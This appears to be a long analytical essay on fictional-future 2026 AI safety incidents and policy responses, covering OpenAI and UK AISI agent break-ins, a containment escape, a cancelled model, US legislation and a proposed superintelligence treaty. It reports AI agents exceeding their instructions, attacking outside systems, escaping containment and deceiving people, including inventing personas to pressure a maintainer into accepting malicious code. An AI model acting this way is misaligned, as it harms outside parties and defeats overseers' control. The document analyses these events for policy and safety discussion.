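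OpenAI also changed what staff should do when they are unsure about an alert. After the most serious alerts, they have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and the company expects them to pause the work if they cannot. In June the test continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule the same uncertainty would be a reason to stop.

The company also said it would revise its safety framework to cover training and internal use more fully. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it describes were still theoretical.

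OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the critical level, but the company judged Astra's safeguards strong enough for release. In a new test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual protections went after forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough. Astra went on sale on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, and Axios covered the launch in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

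The repairs soon proved inadequate. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer, though they did not appear to have exposed any non-public information. Hours later it paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counts this as the second halt in three months. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked the pause to a separate containment failure on September 20, and that a kill switch had also failed.

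Three days after the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). In tests, it had deceived people more than earlier models did and had been more likely to exceed its instructions.

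The table lists what OpenAI held back in these months and what became of it. The last release comes from Mowshowitz's newsletter.

| What OpenAI held back | What happened next |
|---|---|
| The research model behind most of the intrusion | OpenAI locked it away, and had never planned to release it |
| Some training of models meant for release | Resumed in stages after two weeks, under stricter controls |
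| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on August 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Went on sale on September 3 |
| Training of the latest models, paused again on September 25 | OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with GPT-6.2 Astra following in November |

### The British test and Anthropic's decision

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar accident the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer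 refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's staff reacted much faster than OpenAI's. The misconduct began on July 25, a security alert flagged it on the morning of July 28, and within an hour AISI's staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But AISI had made some of the same mistakes as OpenAI. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and nobody was watching the exercise as it ran. AISI admitted that it had once judged this risk acceptable and had not revisited the judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also planned to have METR review the incident.

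AISI sells no product and has no competitors, so commercial pressure cannot explain its lapse. Its staff wanted to prevent such accidents, since that is the institute's purpose. They were late to change a rule that suited weaker models, more because they lacked time than because they lacked will. AISI's lapse makes it somewhat less likely that greed or indifference was the main cause at OpenAI, but it does not excuse the decision of June 27.

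Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after staff accidentally left them with an internet connection, and Meta disclosed a similar case. Yet in mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards described there. Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

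Anthropic's position is defensible if its safeguards work. A company that already has good monitoring should not have to stop because a rival neglected it. But in the British tests, which had ended less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic's model had caused nearly all the trouble, although AISI had switched off some of the model's normal protections. In October Anthropic published an assessment of those tests and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

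Some of the company's own staff expressed less confidence than the report did. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, wrote that no laboratory had a robust solution and that his company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He also supported a coordinated slowdown, which senior figures at several AI companies had endorsed in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier".

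### Negligence, bad security or a company that stops

Pessimists can read the summer's events as confirmation of their premise. OpenAI had warnings, the means to stop, and monitoring tools it was not using. It learned of the attack a week late. Its investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. OODA Loop's *What Happened* includes a critique that blames "irresponsible decisions" and concludes that OpenAI "doesn't get it" even after delaying Astra.

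The charge of negligence is fair, but nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew its agents were attacking another company and let them continue. People who each knew part of what was happening underestimated it, much as health officials underestimated COVID-19 in February 2020. The agents left thousands of messages in plain view and crashed a server, so this is still a bad sign for anyone hoping that developers will notice a subtler danger in time.

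Others see an ordinary security failure described in the language of science fiction. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, attacks an essay that described the agents as a series of secret civilisations. He quotes the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, who says such language distracts from lax containment and testing. He also quotes the investor Jared Kubin, who thought OpenAI had got wrong something any beginner in computer security learns.

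If Marcus is right, the incident is weaker evidence that alignment is hard, but it reflects worse on OpenAI. It would mean that a company that once gave itself four years to align a superintelligence had failed at routine precautions. Routine failures are also easier to fix, and OpenAI spent August fixing them.

The British case counts against this reading. AISI had given the agents there internet access, so they did not have to break out, and one still tried to deceive strangers. When AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. Better security would have limited the damage in both cases without changing how the models behaved. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better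 security.

Cotra, who took part in the outside investigation, is more alarmed. Platformer quotes her as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", because another jump of the same size might lead agents to secretly establish themselves inside an AI company. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot that might be the last. This was her personal view, and the investigation's report contains no such forecast.

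The optimistic reading is that companies stop when they are frightened enough. OpenAI gave up weeks of training while competing with other companies, accepted a permanent cost for monitoring and cancelled a finished model. Helen Toner, who had no reason to flatter Altman, called the August pause a positive sign. The cancellation is the best evidence, since OpenAI acted on its own tests before release, whereas in July it had acted only after a victim went public.

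OpenAI's restraint also undercuts a strong version of the race argument, in which no company can slow down alone. OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic did not, and it was still among the leaders afterwards. But a two-week delay is much easier for a company to absorb than a two-year one. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched three other models that month, so customers still had new models to use.

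OpenAI also had reasons to pause besides conscience. Both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public, several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, and state attorneys general were asking for documents. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate, but he also thought more researchers would have quit without a pause. He expected the length of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment.

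The order of events in the autumn suggests that by then OpenAI's lack of skill was a bigger problem than any lack of will. The company restarted its largest run on August 28, saying that the new security requirements were in place, and the next containment failure came 23 days later. It had been willing to stop and had spent heavily on repairs, but it misjudged when it was ready to restart, and outsiders had no say in that judgment. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling the model but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

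## What governments did about frontier AI in 2026

When 2026 began, hardly any law let a government decide whether a frontier model was safe enough to release. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and be able to shut those models down. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety framework and to report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, to take effect in 2027. According to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, late changes replaced its mandatory safety duties with transparency requirements like California's, though it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents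 and penalties of up to $3 million. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act had required makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, but the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026. The Commission had also proposed delaying the act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027.

### A review that is voluntary on paper

The Trump administration first tried to weaken state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over them. His officials became more worried about frontier models in the spring, after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well AI could find and exploit software flaws. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models before release, according to the Washington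 Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that built on those agreements. For several days beforehand, observers had believed that David Sacks, Elon Musk and others had talked him out of it. The order invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. R&D World notes that the period had come down from 90 days.

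In August the detailed framework was still private. Fortune (2026) reported that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either term. Smaller developers complained that a few dominant companies were shaping the rules, and feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models.

A developer can legally refuse the review, but in *AI #179 Part 2* Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, calls it mandatory in practice. Anthropic's experience in June suggests why a company might not want to risk refusing.

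### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable the same week, according to *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

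According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government issued the order because another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anyone who used it could get unrestricted help finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a separate regulation that lets his department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach a hostile country's military intelligence service.

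Both were a stretch. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also said, in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using software over the internet does not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to change that, which suggests that the department did not yet have the power it was using. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that outsiders at first had to work from Anthropic's description of the order, because the government had not published the text.

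On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners, including American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he ended the 18-day standoff with a letter dropping the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Scribner's *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added safeguards before Mythos returned.

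The episode counts against the belief that governments cannot stop a powerful AI company. The administration got two of the world's most capable models taken offline on the day it gave the order, without any law written for the purpose. But officials were worried about foreign hackers and spies, and the order did not prevent Anthropic from training a more capable successor. The worldwide shutdown was also partly an accident, since Americans could have kept using both models if Anthropic had been able to tell which users were American.

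The government was willing to act here and did so quickly, but it showed less skill. It had published no standard that the models had failed or would have to meet. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former member of Trump's White House staff, who thinks the dangers are real, doubts that the administration can write a good safety standard soon, partly because it has too few technical experts.

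### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a one-sentence request for the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance for controlling the speed of "automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* gives the full wording.

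The signatories asked for a way to slow AI down but left open when anyone should use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter does not call for a pause. It had 1,134 signatories at first, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* counts more than 1,290. The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever.

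People at OpenAI did not all think AI development needed to slow soon. Leo Gao compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Sam Altman told reporters in Washington that he would not use the word "deceleration".

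Some executives made more specific proposals. Amodei suggested an agency, similar to the one that regulates aviation, that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, wanted a body to review models before launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

### Why companies ask someone else to stop the race

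The prisoner's dilemma is the usual explanation for why people building a technology would ask the government to help them build it more slowly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied it to the letter. In the table, two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented and show how much each company values each outcome, with Company A's number first.

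| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So they both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down.

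A government can change this by punishing companies that race. Racing always gains a company one point here, so a two-point penalty makes slowing down the better choice if inspectors catch cheating more than half the time. If they catch it less often, the expected penalty is less than one point and both companies go back to racing. A rule would therefore do little without a way to check compliance, which is why the signatories asked for technical tools as well as political ones.

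The table may also be wrong about the companies' preferences. An executive who believes that a race could kill everyone should prefer slowing down together to racing alone. If the lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, each company does best by doing whatever the other does. The companies then need a reliable way to see that the other has slowed down, but no penalty. Anthropic's current policy fits this version fairly well, because its promises to delay depend largely on whether rivals are close behind and how careful they are.

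The companies' behaviour in 2026 does not settle which version is right. Scribner reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. In the first table, neither company would have paused at all. But the pauses were short, and a company can pause briefly without losing its place in the race.

A less flattering explanation is that asking for rules carries little risk when nobody expects to get them. Leading the Future, a political fund that Mowshowitz describes as mainly representing OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, ran attack ads against a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act. Around the time of the July letter, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also signed a public letter supporting open-weight models. Anyone can download and run such a model, so neither its developer nor a government can recall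 it.

Still, many signatories were researchers with no control over their companies' lobbying, and some kept arguing the point. In early September Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

### "Morally binding" promises

The White House preferred an agreement with the companies to a law. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but there was no penalty for breaking them, according to Duball's *White House,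 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Trump soon announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On December 3 the force published its first deadlines. By December 31 each company is to set up an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold its first board review. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

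Dates make it easier to see who has kept a promise, so this is an improvement on September. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset it. Companies also have a mediocre record on their earlier promises to the Biden White House.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced dozens of AI bills in 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven cleared a committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trump opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that progress in AI had made the House's earlier plans obsolete and that agreement on new ones was "elusive".

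The table gives the main proposals that concern frontier AI. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits, risk assessments and incident reports from the largest developers | Introduced in July with support from both parties, then revised by a Democratic sponsor |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require large developers to be able to shut a model down or cut off its users | Introduced in July with support from both parties |
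| Stop Rogue AI Act | Set security rules for AI agents | Under consideration in the House since September |
| MONITOR Act | Require a license before a developer releases an advanced model | Newly introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on the pace of development | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| Ban on superintelligence | Forbid its development permanently | Under discussion, with little sign of wide support |

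The original FRONTIER Act would have turned the approach of SB 53 and the RAISE Act into national law. Its requirements grow with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also included an emergency power to shut models down, but in return states would have permanently lost the right to make their own rules. Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the bill closely, objected that only one Commerce Department official could enforce it, so it would go unenforced if that official was not interested. He also saw nothing in it that required developers to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it.

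The AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed it within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes it as authorising the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Mowshowitz supports the bill but found obvious gaps. The maximum fine is about $20 million a day, which a leading company could easily pay to keep selling its best model. Coverage depends on a model's past revenue, so the bill would not cover a new model on its first day. It also exempts open-weight models, because a kill switch cannot work on them.

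The strongest proposals came at the end of the year. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a full draft followed about two weeks later. Under the bill, government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable when their models harmed outsiders by acting in unintended ways. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, so it could effectively ban fully automated AI research. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the act the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development.

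They also identify the bill's main weakness, which is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once. The bill also has to start again in the new Congress, because bills that haven't passed lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then be in control, which should help it get a vote, but Trump could still veto it.

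### Anthropic's draft and a lawsuit

Companies that ask for regulation also try to shape it. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

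A court would have found that standard hard to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI realised what the agents were doing until a week after the worst of it. Anthropic may simply have wanted to protect developers from arbitrary orders like the one it received in June. Even so, the draft gave the government less power than Amodei's comparison with aviation had implied.

On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. They don't need a new law or the president's agreement, but a judge would have to stretch consumer law a long way to halt an entire industry,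 and appeals could take years.

### California's second thoughts

State governments moved further than Congress. Newsom signed two more laws, one that sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess models for safety and one that creates a public register of AI auditors. Three states have begun to lay the groundwork for outside checks, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

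On November 18, Newsom's government went much further and published recommendations for mandatory state standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom, who thought SB 1047 went too far in 2024, was now asking for powers that the bill had not contained. The legislature has not adopted the recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January.

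California's AI policy could matter well outside the state, since most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there. Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will influence rules elsewhere in the country and abroad.

### China

Neither California nor Congress can make rules for Chinese developers, and politicians who oppose a slowdown usually say that China would take the lead. The US and Chinese governments held a formal meeting about AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. No agreement between the two countries limits how fast their companies may develop AI.

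In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was thinking more about competition. Mowshowitz reports that the White House considered banning Chinese open-weight models as a security risk, and that Lutnick met American developers to discuss how their own open-weight models could catch up. The race between the two countries resembles the race between companies, except that no government above them can penalize them. They therefore have to rely on agreements they can verify, and the July signatories were asking Washington to start work on such agreements.

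### Did the warnings change anything?

Soares predicted that governments would respond badly to a warning even if it alarmed them. Whether events in 2026 support his prediction depends a good deal on what counts as a response.

Warnings drew attention. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached a huge audience in September, and Bernie Sanders called on fellow senators to meet about the danger. Schiff (2026) asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel", and introduced the MONITOR Act about three months later.

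The proposals also became much more serious. In December 2025 the president was trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. A year later three substantial bills would have let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would have overridden stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues see this as an "immensely positive sign", because vague calls for action had turned into detailed legislation. The speed of the first bills also suggests that preparation helps. The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is too little time to write a bill of that scope.

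Governments imposed few binding rules on frontier AI in 2026. The one federal order that forced a company to withdraw models lasted 18 days and came before the July break-in. Every measure the White House took afterwards was voluntary. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the danger. The September agreement provided none of the three.

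Four months without a federal law is only weak evidence that Congress won't pass a strong one, though. Congress took almost three years to pass its main pandemic preparedness law after COVID-19 arrived. If a Congress that was going to pass a strong AI law had only a 10 percent chance of doing so within four months, someone who gave such a law a 50 percent chance in July should still give it 47 percent in December.

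The effect on risk is the hardest to judge, and probably the smallest so far. A 30-day review before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Outside auditors might have asked why nobody was monitoring the tests, but the companies have not yet shown how much auditors will be allowed to see. The measures that reach furthest into a company's internal operations are in the SAFE AI Act and California's recommendations, and neither is in force.

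People who say governments moved fast in 2026 are right by the usual standards of politics, but pessimists judge them against the pace of AI. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in September 2028. If Anthropic's models kept improving at the doubled pace METR estimated in the autumn, they would progress as much in that time as they would have in three years at the old rate.

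## The pessimists' proposal for a treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades. It would require far more of governments than any bill before Congress in 2026. The proposal seems odd coming from MIRI, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments to fail at much easier tasks. In 2022 Soares treated the lack of a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research as a sign that the world would fail to coordinate on AI.

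### What the book's title claims

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods, not a prediction that anyone will. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, put it slightly more softly, calling everyone's death "the most likely outcome". Mowshowitz accepts the title with "probably" added before "dies".

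This conditional claim hardly depends on the low opinion of institutions. MIRI (September 2025) imagined a single frontier AI project under tight international controls, with all other development banned. Such a world would have ended the race and would be far better coordinated than the real one. MIRI still considered it "by far the likeliest outcome" that everyone dies, because the project's staff would lack the skill to align what they built, even if they had plenty of will and time.

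Institutions affect the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence at all. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure of the claim in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If she also thinks nothing will stop the companies, her p(doom) is 95 percent. If she instead gives a lasting halt a 40 percent chance, her p(doom) falls to 57 percent, even though she is just as sure of the claim. Campaigning for a treaty is therefore consistent with the book, because a treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence.

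### How the agreement would work

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would try to include every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

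The draft treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that it would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times as many operations. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

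To enforce the limits, the coalition would track AI chips. Frontier training needs thousands of these expensive chips, and only a few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years.

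Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip allowance would have to shrink to less than one chip after three years to give the same protection, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

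The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make cheating harder to detect. It allows work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview many of them and encourage colleagues to report violations. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

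Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them. If a government were caught building superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording is broad enough to cover sabotage and military attack. Abecassis describes the coalition as a defensive military alliance against a shared threat.

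### What has been tried before

Most parts of the agreement resemble something governments already do, but each would also require something new.

| Part of the agreement | Closest precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | The amounts of nuclear material that inspectors must account for | The dangerous amount is unknown and shrinks as algorithms improve |
| Monitoring of chips | Inspections of nuclear sites and chemical plants | Officials would have to find huge numbers of chips already in private hands |
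| Limits on research | Secrecy about nuclear weapons design | The ban would cover much of a large civilian science |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, and Israel's 1981 air strike on an Iraqi reactor | Two rival powers would enforce the rules together, perhaps against a nuclear-armed state |

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical treaty is a more encouraging model than the biological weapons treaty because its inspectors regularly visit private factories. It also lets any member demand a search at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but this right does little good if governments are afraid to use it, and no member invoked it in the treaty's first 25 years.

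The limits on research have the weakest precedent. The American ban on gain-of-function research applies only to federally funded work. Great powers have also usually bargained over weapons they hoped never to use, whereas AI is a profitable industry that both governments want to lead. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, admits in its introduction that its drafters are "not policymakers" and don't know international law well.

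The November 2025 draft may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues thought it would work if governments adopted it then, but warned that controls on training would no longer be enough once AI could do a substantial share of AI research. Governments would then also have to control how companies run their existing models, which is far more intrusive. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI may already have reached that point. If so, the delay has made an adequate treaty harder to negotiate and check.

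### How the authors' hopes changed

In his 2022 "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky expected almost nothing from governments. In March 2023 he nevertheless called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI made a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development its objective. It expected governments to be hard to persuade, but called this "the most viable path".

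In August 2025 Soares said that "we've run out of time" for adequate technical safeguards, according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). In September *Wired* reported that even the book's authors did not expect the world to take the steps they asked for. The draft agreement concedes that the political will "does not exist today", and MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) says the sample treaty was meant to show that a global halt is possible.

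By the autumn of 2026 the pessimists sounded more hopeful. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". They noted that a congressman had held it up in Congress, though they also recounted the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Soon afterwards, MIRI announced that "the global conversation on AI has begun", and pointed to Coxon's resignation and the employees' call for a way to slow down. In October it updated a memo of statements since 2017 in which Chinese officials showed interest in governing AI internationally.

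These are signs of greater hope that people will listen, but they are not a forecast of success. The technical claim has hardly changed, since Soares was still calling everyone's death the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. Much of the new political support is for something milder than a halt. In September, world leaders at the UN called for reining in the race, but Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, replied for the Future of Life Institute that practical solutions were also needed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

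In *Today might be my last birthday*, one supporter of a halt writes that he used to pay governments little attention because he thought they "could not be sufficiently sane to intervene", but that he no longer believes this. He says some officials now listen to scientists, helped by Hinton's Nobel Prize and the 2023 statement on extinction risk that hundreds of scientists signed. Getting some officials to listen falls far short of a treaty, but he had doubted that even this was possible. He also says that so few companies control the supply of AI chips that the United States and China could stop the race together, even if the United States could not do it alone.

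### Whether an inadequate civilization could sign it

Critics can still object that the treaty needs a more competent civilization than its supporters think we have. Leaders would have to act before a catastrophe, and rivals would have to let each other's inspectors into their most valuable data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares's view of institutions implies that this will not happen, so if it might well happen, their view seems to be wrong.

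The objection does apply to anyone who gives the treaty more than a 10 percent chance of permanently preventing doom and also puts p(doom) above 90 percent, because those estimates are inconsistent. But a person can advocate a treaty without expecting to get one, and *Wired*'s report suggests that the authors did so in 2025.

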